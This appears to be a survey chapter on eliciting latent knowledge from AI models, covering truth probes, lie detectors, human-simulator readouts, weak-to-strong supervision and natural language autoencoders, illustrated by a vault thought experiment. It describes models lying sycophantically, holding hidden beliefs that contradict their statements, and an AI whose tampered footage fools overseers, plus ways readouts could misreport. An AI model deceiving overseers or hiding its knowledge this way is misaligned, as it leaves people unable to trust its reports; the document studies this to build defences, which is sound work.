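Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the same loss. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, giving *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for those questions and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

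They also proved that we can make any probe give any answers we like without changing its loss. To reverse its answer to a question, we subtract both probabilities from 1. This doesn't change the consistency term, or the confidence term once we correct it to reward probabilities near 1 as well as near 0.

Like Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps, these results show only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

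In one experiment, CCS usually did well at judging whether a film review was positive. Then the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word, so these probes must have detected how that word combined with the answer before it. A probe trained on the correct answers still worked, which shows that the activations contained the information about the review.

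Two standard methods that ignore consistency made the same mistake. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts them into two clusters. The first had done almost as well as CCS in the original tests, with 70.1% accuracy. This suggests the consistency requirement contributes little, and that CCS works when truth happens to be the most prominent difference within the pairs. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) identifies the same assumption behind unsupervised probes in general.

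### Whose belief has the probe found?

Farquhar and colleagues also got probes to pick up someone else's opinion, which is easier to mistake for a model's belief than the word "Banana" is. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whom everyone copied, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This effect was harder to produce in a model trained to follow instructions, but it appeared when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

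In another version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two methods that ignore consistency mostly gave the right answer.

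Adding more consistency requirements might not solve this, because Alice's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's. Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many for this to work, since representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict what they will write. But they concede that their probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matches the one in her opinion.

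In the vault case, Alice's equivalent is a person watching the footage. If the predictor represents what that person would conclude, those conclusions could form a consistent set of answers. CCS might then produce a human simulator without any labeled examples.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a language model's default belief as what its usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They instructed three models to play characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, an ancient astronomer and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They then tested whether existing probes followed the assistant's beliefs or the character's.

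The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the assistant gave the true answers and the characters gave the false ones. But a probe could score this high by detecting that the model was playing a character. When the researchers put both answers after the instructions to play the character, some probes' scores hardly changed, while others were below chance. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

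Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", followed it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, and it scored 0.98 whether or not both answers followed the character's instructions. Other confounders probably remain. On the model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the square-bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

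In these tests, the researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. A probe that ignores the flat-earther could therefore be tracking the assistant's beliefs, the truth, or what well-informed people think, since all three always matched. The definition also doesn't apply to the vault predictor, which outputs footage and has no assistant persona whose statements could settle what it believes.

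### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Training a probe on correct answers avoids some of the problems with CCS, but the probe may still learn something other than truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested a method developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which trains probes on labeled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. A probe on the last layer of LLaMA 30B was right 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

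They then added the original facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53%, and the best layer they tried reached 60%. The probes seemed to have learned a feature that correlates with truth mainly in sentences without "not".

CCS also failed on these sentences. Its probes had very low losses but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had learned to detect negation. On the last layer, they gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not the statements were true. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but did not.

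Researchers can add negated sentences to the training data, but properties like "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists" are harder to rule out. People can confidently label only statements whose truth is well established, and on those statements these properties tend to coincide with truth. "Commonly believed" can also satisfy the CCS loss if people believe exactly one statement in every pair.

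### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that no single test can identify a belief. They propose four standards and consider a representation more belief-like the better it meets them.

| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right answers to questions that researchers can answer and expect the model to get right | "Banana" or "Shed", and opinions assigned to Alice at random | "Commonly believed" |
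| Coherence | Consistent answers when sentences are negated, combined or reworded | Features that depend on phrasing, such as "true and contains no negation" | The consistent beliefs of another person |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding the answer works on every subject | A feature that tracks truth only for sentences about cities | Other general properties, such as "easy to verify online" |
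| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Information that a probe can extract but the model ignores | Alice's opinion, if the model uses it as evidence about the review |

Accuracy is a version of charity that maximizes truth, but only on easy questions. Herrmann and Levinstein considered following Lewis and asking for reasonable beliefs instead, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test.

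Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper shows why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to identify a network's beliefs, because the network must also use the information the probe finds. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about whether stocks will rise or fall. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's opinions, but his uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. A probe might likewise extract accurate answers that the network doesn't believe or use.

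To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can alter it, as in the Othello work. For example, she could change a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation. But the effect of a false belief also depends on the model's goals, and true beliefs help a model deceive people as well as inform them.

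A simple version of this test could choose the wrong state in the vault example. While a thief's recording is playing, changing the state that tracks the diamond might not affect the predicted footage, since the camera will show a diamond either way. Changing the state that tracks the footage would affect the prediction immediately. A researcher who looked only at the next few frames would conclude that the predictor uses the footage state and doesn't use the diamond state. She would need to check predictions about later events, such as what the camera will show when the recording ends.

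### Is there one truth direction?

A strongly uniform representation would be a single truth direction that works on every sentence. As of 2026, researchers can find directions that work across many topics, but no known direction reliably works across all kinds of statements, instructions and lies.

Later work partly solved the problem with negation. *Truth is Universal*, by Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), described a classifier that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It used two dimensions, whereas earlier probes had failed on negated sentences because they used only one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when sentences are negated.

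*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for reasoning. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions and how well they worked on other tasks.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

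They also did badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked only literal truth would therefore fail, so the result partly reflects the difference between truth and honesty.

A probe trained on all of these cases performed well on all of them, so a general direction exists. After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues still found specialized directions that worked for one kind of statement and were nearly useless for the rest.

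The general direction may not meet the standard of use. Ying and colleagues changed the activations along each direction in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how strongly the model favored correct answers to factual questions. Most specialized directions increased this preference slightly, while the general one reduced it. It may be a combination that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The experiment may also have been a poor test of the general direction, because it used only factual questions and that direction reflected sycophancy as well. If the result holds up, a researcher who chooses the most uniform representation could pick one that plays no part in the model's answers.

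Two models have separate activation spaces, so they can't literally share a direction, but they may share a pattern. Ying and colleagues found that in several models from both the Llama and Qwen families, sycophantic lies looked less like other falsehoods after the training that turns a model into an assistant. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that 14 small models from six families share a geometry whose number of dimensions depends on the model's knowledge.

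*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt got the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. The paper also tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a method that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The paper concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

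## How a readout trained on human answers learns human mistakes

When people supply the answers for training, a readout can get a perfect score by predicting what people would say, mistakes included.

Christiano and colleagues used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events that its cameras don't reveal. They began with a readout trained on scenes where people can be sure of the answer. In these scenes, a weak AI operates a vault in ways that people can follow, and tampers with the cameras only in obvious ways. Engineers then hope that the readout will still report what the model knows when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

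Christiano and colleagues judge a method by looking for any plausible situation in which it would fail, even an unlikely one. Their argument shows that this method could produce a human simulator, but we would need experiments to learn how often it would.

### Two world-models and two maps

In an earlier, more mathematical version of the problem, Christiano described a person's world-model as four things:

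- *S*, the set of possible trajectories, each of which is a full history of events, such as where every object in the vault is at every moment.
- *P*, the probability that the person gives to each trajectory.
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- *O*, a function that gives the observation each trajectory would produce.

The AI has its own versions of three of these, *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′. It shares Ω with the person because both receive the same videos. Its trajectories may look nothing like hers. She might track the diamond using a few options, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the AI records what is at every point in space.

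The intended map, *c*, takes each of the AI's trajectories to the person's trajectory for the same events. In this example, *c* goes through the points one by one, finds the diamond, and picks the option that covers its location. A direct translator uses *c* to answer a question *q* after an observation ω:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

We can read this from the inside out. The AI works out how probable each of its trajectories *s*′ is, given the observation. The map *c* puts those probabilities into the person's terms. The function called Answer then reads off the reply, as she would if she held those beliefs. A human simulator skips the AI's beliefs and starts from hers:

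HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

The person in this formula is idealized. She reasons perfectly, so her mistakes come only from the limits of her world-model.

HumanAnswer doesn't look like a translation of the AI's states, but we can write it as one by using an indirect map, *c*\*:

*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′))

This map takes one of the AI's trajectories, generates the video that trajectory would produce, and returns what a person would conclude from the video. The two maps differ only when the video is misleading.

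| The AI's trajectory | What the camera shows | Result of *c* | Result of *c*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | A diamond | There | Almost certainly there |
| Diamond gone, camera working | An empty pedestal | Gone | Almost certainly gone |
| Diamond gone, camera playing a recording | A diamond | Gone | Almost certainly there |

The existence of *c* is an assumption. *Prizes for ELK proposals* justifies it by supposing that both world-models reflect the same reality, so some map between them exists. Researchers at the center did not know how to construct this map, and they worried that searching for any map at all would find the human simulator instead.

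### The vault in numbers

Suppose a person is 99% sure, before looking, that the diamond is in the vault. If it is there, the camera will certainly show it. If it is gone, she thinks there is a 0.001 chance that the camera will show a false image of it. She then sees a clean image of the diamond. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is there is now:

(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.001) = 0.99 / 0.99001 ≈ 0.99999

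The AI has received the same footage but has detected tampering, and gives a 2% probability that the diamond is there. IntendedAnswer is therefore 2% and HumanAnswer is 99.999%.

Being more suspicious of cameras would barely help the person. Even if she thought that every thief faked the footage, she would still put the probability that the diamond was there at 0.99. That was her estimate before she saw the image, and the image would give her no reason to change it. To get from 0.99 to 0.02, she would need evidence about 4,850 times as likely if the diamond were gone as if it were there. The AI may have found such evidence in details of the footage that look like noise to her.

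Making the AI better informed doesn't improve the human simulator's answer either. *c*\* maps every trajectory that produces this footage to 0.99999, so the human simulator gives that answer whether the AI's own probability is 0.02 or 0.98.

### When the labels contain mistakes

Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and fake footage fools them in 100. The predictor correctly represents the diamond's location in every scene.

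| Readout | Agrees with the labels | Agrees with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100% | 99% |
| Direct translator | 99% | 100% |

Training scores the readout only on its agreement with the labels, so it favors the human simulator. Discarding the scenes the labelers doubted wouldn't change this, because they felt sure about the ones that fooled them.

Training also penalizes a direct translator more when the AI is more confident that the labelers are wrong. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a readout gives to the human label. If the labelers mistakenly believe the diamond is still there, a direct translator that gives their label a probability of 0.02 gets a penalty of 3.9, while the human simulator's penalty is close to zero. If the AI were surer of the theft and that probability were 0.0001, the direct translator's penalty would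 be 9.2.

The human simulator can reach 100% only if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a second labeler is never fooled but presses the wrong key in a random 1% of scenes. She is as accurate as the others, but a readout can't predict her mistakes without memorizing them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyzes this difference for models that learn from weaker supervisors. A student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from.

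*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the result for agents that earn reward by answering questions. The evaluator, which can be a person or an automated system, rewards any answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

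Training can still fail when the feedback is perfect, although failure is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce the evaluation simulator if the method does not favor some agents over others that do equally well in training. They give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may learn to predict the engineer's judgments, and it will then approve code whose flaws are too subtle for her to notice.

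The proofs assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so no one needs a map like *c*. Human simulators are therefore a danger even when there is nothing to translate. But the second theorem does not rule out a method that does have a preference, such as one that inspects the agent's internal states and favors honest ones.

Fitting a readout to human labels is a mechanical form of the principle of charity, because it assumes that the model agrees with the labelers about every labeled scene and picks the translation that makes this true. Unless the labelers are omniscient, like Davidson's imagined interpreter, the readout can output "the diamond is there" when the AI represents the diamond as gone. A good fit doesn't show that the translation is right, since it is easy to find some translation that makes a given set of answers true.

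### Why the wrong map may also be simpler

If the labelers make no mistakes, the two readouts score equally well, and training may settle on whichever is simpler. Christiano worried that the simpler one would be the human simulator, even in an AI that had no other reason to model people.

Both readouts need the AI's world-model and an understanding of the question. The direct translator also needs *c*, while the human simulator needs the person's world-model. Which readout is simpler therefore depends on whether *c* or the person's world-model takes longer to describe. If the AI models the world as particles, *c* has to specify which arrangements of particles count as diamonds, thieves and cameras. The person's world-model may be shorter, because people seem to learn by looking for simple models that predict what they observe, and nothing comparable keeps *c* short.

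Christiano saw a possible gap in this argument. Someone who has the AI's world-model and *c* can work out most of the person's world-model from them. If the system has to predict people anyway, learning *c* could save at least as much work as it takes, because the system wouldn't have to learn the person's world-model separately. He also thought that *c* might be simple. He described the whole argument as shaky and wanted to check it against concrete examples. He didn't believe that people think the way his formulas describe, but he expected the same difficulty to arise in more realistic cases.

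### Ways to favor the intended map

One remedy Christiano proposes is to penalize discontinuous maps, whose translations change a lot when events change only slightly. For example, two thefts might be almost identical, except that a flawless recording hides one and the recording of the other flickers once. The intended map translates both as "the diamond is gone". The indirect map translates the first as "the diamond is there" and the second as something like "someone has hacked the camera".

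More generally, they could take a change *t*, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left", and require that it commute with translation:

*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) = *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′))

Here *f* makes the change in the person's world-model and *f*′ makes it in the AI's. Making the change and then translating should give the same result as translating and then making the change. But someone first has to find *f*′, which means knowing how the AI's world-model represents a turn of the camera. Christiano saw no good way to learn this without relying on *c*\*, and the test would then depend on the map it was supposed to exclude. Engineers could instead assume that changing a few bits of the AI's state is always a small change, but he thought such assumptions would be brittle.

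Another remedy is to make better observations. A human simulator has to reproduce what people would infer from all their sensors. If AI helpers kept designing more ingenious sensors, simulating those inferences might become more complicated than translating directly. But the owner would then have to ask the helpers what the readings mean, which raises the original problem again. There may also be a limit to how ingenious sensors can get. If helpers can only build smaller and smaller cameras, a readout could learn about those once and go on simulating. Christiano guessed that the approach would either succeed completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give the intended map only a modest advantage.

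He also suggested writing at least part of *c* in a form that people can read, though he had no algorithm for doing so. This seems more feasible for *c* than for most of what a network learns, because people already understand *c*'s outputs.

Another proposal from the Alignment Research Center's contest uses pairs of worlds in which different events produce identical footage. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so engineers could reward readouts whose answers differ, without needing any labels. But a readout could earn this reward by responding to any difference between the two worlds, such as whether it is raining outside, and still be wrong about the diamond.

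### How much do strong models copy weak supervisors?

The first large measurements came in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of fallible people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The large model was the student and the small one its supervisor. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

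PGR = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

| Task | PGR after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
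| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but they also copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 80%. The supervisor's correct answers can account for agreement on at most 70% of the questions, so the student must share its mistakes on at least 10%.

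With longer training, students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes. On the ChatGPT task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping each run when the student performed best would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expected that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would teach students to imitate their supervisors perfectly.

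However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. This didn't work on every task, but with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

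Results with human supervisors may be worse than these. The students probably had no existing representation of how a smaller model goes wrong, but a model trained on human writing likely represents human mistakes well. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports rates of belief in the myths of 63% and 51% in two groups of people, compared with between 8% and 24% for four language models asked neutrally. Far more than 1% of those people's labels would be wrong, and the errors would follow patterns that the models have read about many times.

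*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found some evidence that models represent popular belief and truth separately. The direction of its truth probe is nearly perpendicular to that of a probe that distinguishes false statements people of some era believed from other false statements. If so, the activations contain information for both a human simulator and a direct translator, and training on labels that separate the two could determine which one a probe uses. The paper cautions that its truth probe might be tracking how plausible or coherent a statement is.

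Later work has tried to limit the damage from bad labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn when to trust a supervisor. It notes that earlier students still fell short of models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do much more harm when new cases differ from the training cases. The vault owner faces both problems, because the labelers were confident about the fake footage and a stronger AI will produce new kinds of fakes.

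Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much higher PGR. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods for a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with 0.5 billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents took part, each with access to a server that scored its attempts, and that the gain disappeared in production.

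Those scores depended on someone knowing the correct answers. The agents could try a method, see how much of the gap it closed, and adjust it. According to Anthropic's technical report, the main bottleneck is finding measures on which agents can improve without overfitting to them. The vault's owner has no such measure for hidden thefts, because calculating the PGR requires a record of where the diamond really was.

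### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) examines models' activations, whereas weak-to-strong experiments examine a student's answers. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, in Bob's arithmetic a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 is 78. They trained each of eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

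They then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, where the model gives the correct answer. A probe could succeed there by learning to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. To find out which the probes had learned, they tested them on Bob's hardest questions, where the two answers differ.

The best type of probe ranked a true answer above a false one 79% of the time. The figure was 87% for a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions and 53% for one trained on Bob's answers, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. Most of the probes had therefore learned something closer to the truth than to the model's output.

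Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while some on later layers switched to tracking the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as one on the best layer. Researchers can find this layer using only the trusted questions.

CCS, which searches for consistent answers, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage is that it doesn't need labels.

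Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns the normal pattern of the probes' outputs across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. A vault owner could use a warning like this without knowing what the predictor believes.

In the main experiments, the model gave wrong answers but the labels were right. The vault has the opposite problem, which a different test comes closer to. The researchers trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, then tested them on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The probes' answers didn't become correct when the model's did, so the probes had apparently learned Bob's rules. But the truth was available in Bob's prompts too, since a probe trained there on correct answers recovered 98% of the gap.

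Later researchers have varied the design. Von Klinski and colleagues use role-playing to get wrong answers from a model without training it to give them. *MechELK* (2026) first locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, then alters them to check that they affect the output, and finally amplifies them. It reports finding the knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

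Some evidence also suggests that probes trained on truth can end up tracking belief, as a direct translator should. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on models' own answers. The probes didn't reliably identify the correct answers, but their readings predicted whether the model would later take an answer back. The paper concludes that the probes may reflect the model's own judgment, even when that judgment is mistaken.

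### Recovering what the labels got wrong

A readout can't copy mistakes in labels that it never sees. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples by itself, then trained it on the result. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising and adding to them to increase this score:

score = α × predictability − inconsistencies

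The algorithm measures predictability by hiding each label in turn and checking how confidently the model can guess it from the others. Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to the same sum. The number α sets the balance between predictability and inconsistencies. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model understands.

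Wen and colleagues tested this on a task that models do much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right on about 60% of the test examples and 54% of the training examples. The algorithm reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers, while a model prompted with the human labels did worse. The algorithm also did as well as training on the correct answers on a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a readout that predicted popular opinion would often be wrong.

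The algorithm failed when nothing prompted the model to use the right concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing.

This weakness is more dangerous when a different concept fits the data well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use either no labels or labels only for easy questions, including a related algorithm that needs less compute than Wen and colleagues', and found none of them reliable. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation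 usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the character's agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

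Two more of their tests resemble the vault. Thefts are rare, so most unlabeled scenes would be innocent. The researchers imitated this with a training set of computer command sequences, 99% or 100% of which were harmless. Only one method, a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored above 0.75 at telling harmful sequences from harmless ones. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The other test mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the math, so a readout of this kind might indicate a firm belief where the model has none.

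Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and using labels for easy questions together with consistency on hard ones. Both approaches helped in some cases. The researchers warn that failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no answers to check the results against.

Engineers can tell the model how its labels are flawed instead of avoiding flawed labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a model one-digit addition problems along with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for wrongly accepting one. They called *s* the evaluator's suggestibility and varied it between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer earned about as many points on average as rejecting it. They described the evaluator's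 suggestibility in each prompt. After training, they described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, which the model had never encountered.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions obscure a difference between training runs. Six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the description, while the other three kept agreeing with users.

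Harris and colleagues also trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before training on the slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

To use this method for the vault, engineers would need some labelers who are more easily fooled by fake footage than others, and an accurate description of each labeler. They could arrange this for tricks they already know by showing some labelers only the footage and letting others inspect the room. They would then have the readout predict the answers of a labeler whom no footage could fool, and hope it extrapolates correctly to tricks that none of the real labelers noticed.

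## Translators that write descriptions of activations in English

A readout trained on labels works only for questions that someone thought to ask, and the vault's owner may never think to ask whether the camera is replaying last week's footage. Other readouts produce free-form descriptions of an activation, and researchers can train them without labels.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into English and a second to rebuild the activation from the English alone. If the second model succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation, but it may still be false.

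### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. The method uses three copies of one language model:

- The target is the model that researchers want to understand. They leave it unchanged and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
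- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five snippets describing it.
- The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the description, but not the text that the target was processing, and outputs a list of numbers that should match the activation.

Call the activation *h*, the description *z*, and the rebuilt activation *R*(*z*). The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

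loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Training adjusts both models to reduce this loss. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average activation:

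FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can help researchers find problems in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

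### Swapping words without changing the loss

The verbalizer has to be a copy of the target, so the method wouldn't work on the vault predictor, which outputs footage. Suppose instead that a language model runs the vault, and that the verbalizer correctly describes one of the model's activations as "The diamond is gone". Now suppose that the verbalizer swaps the words "gone" and "safe" whenever it writes, and that the reconstructor swaps them back.

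| | Original pair | Scrambled pair |
|---|---|---|
| What the target represents | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Description that people read | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is safe" |
| Description after the reconstructor's exchange | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is gone" |
| Rebuilt activation | *R*("The diamond is gone") | The same |

The same thing works for any scramble that can be undone. Let σ be a rule that turns each text into another and never turns two texts into the same one, and let σ⁻¹ be the rule that reverses it. If *V*(*h*) is the original description, the scrambled verbalizer writes *V*′(*h*) = σ(*V*(*h*)), and the scrambled reconstructor computes *R*′(*z*) = *R*(σ⁻¹(*z*)). Then:

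*R*′(*V*′(*h*)) = *R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

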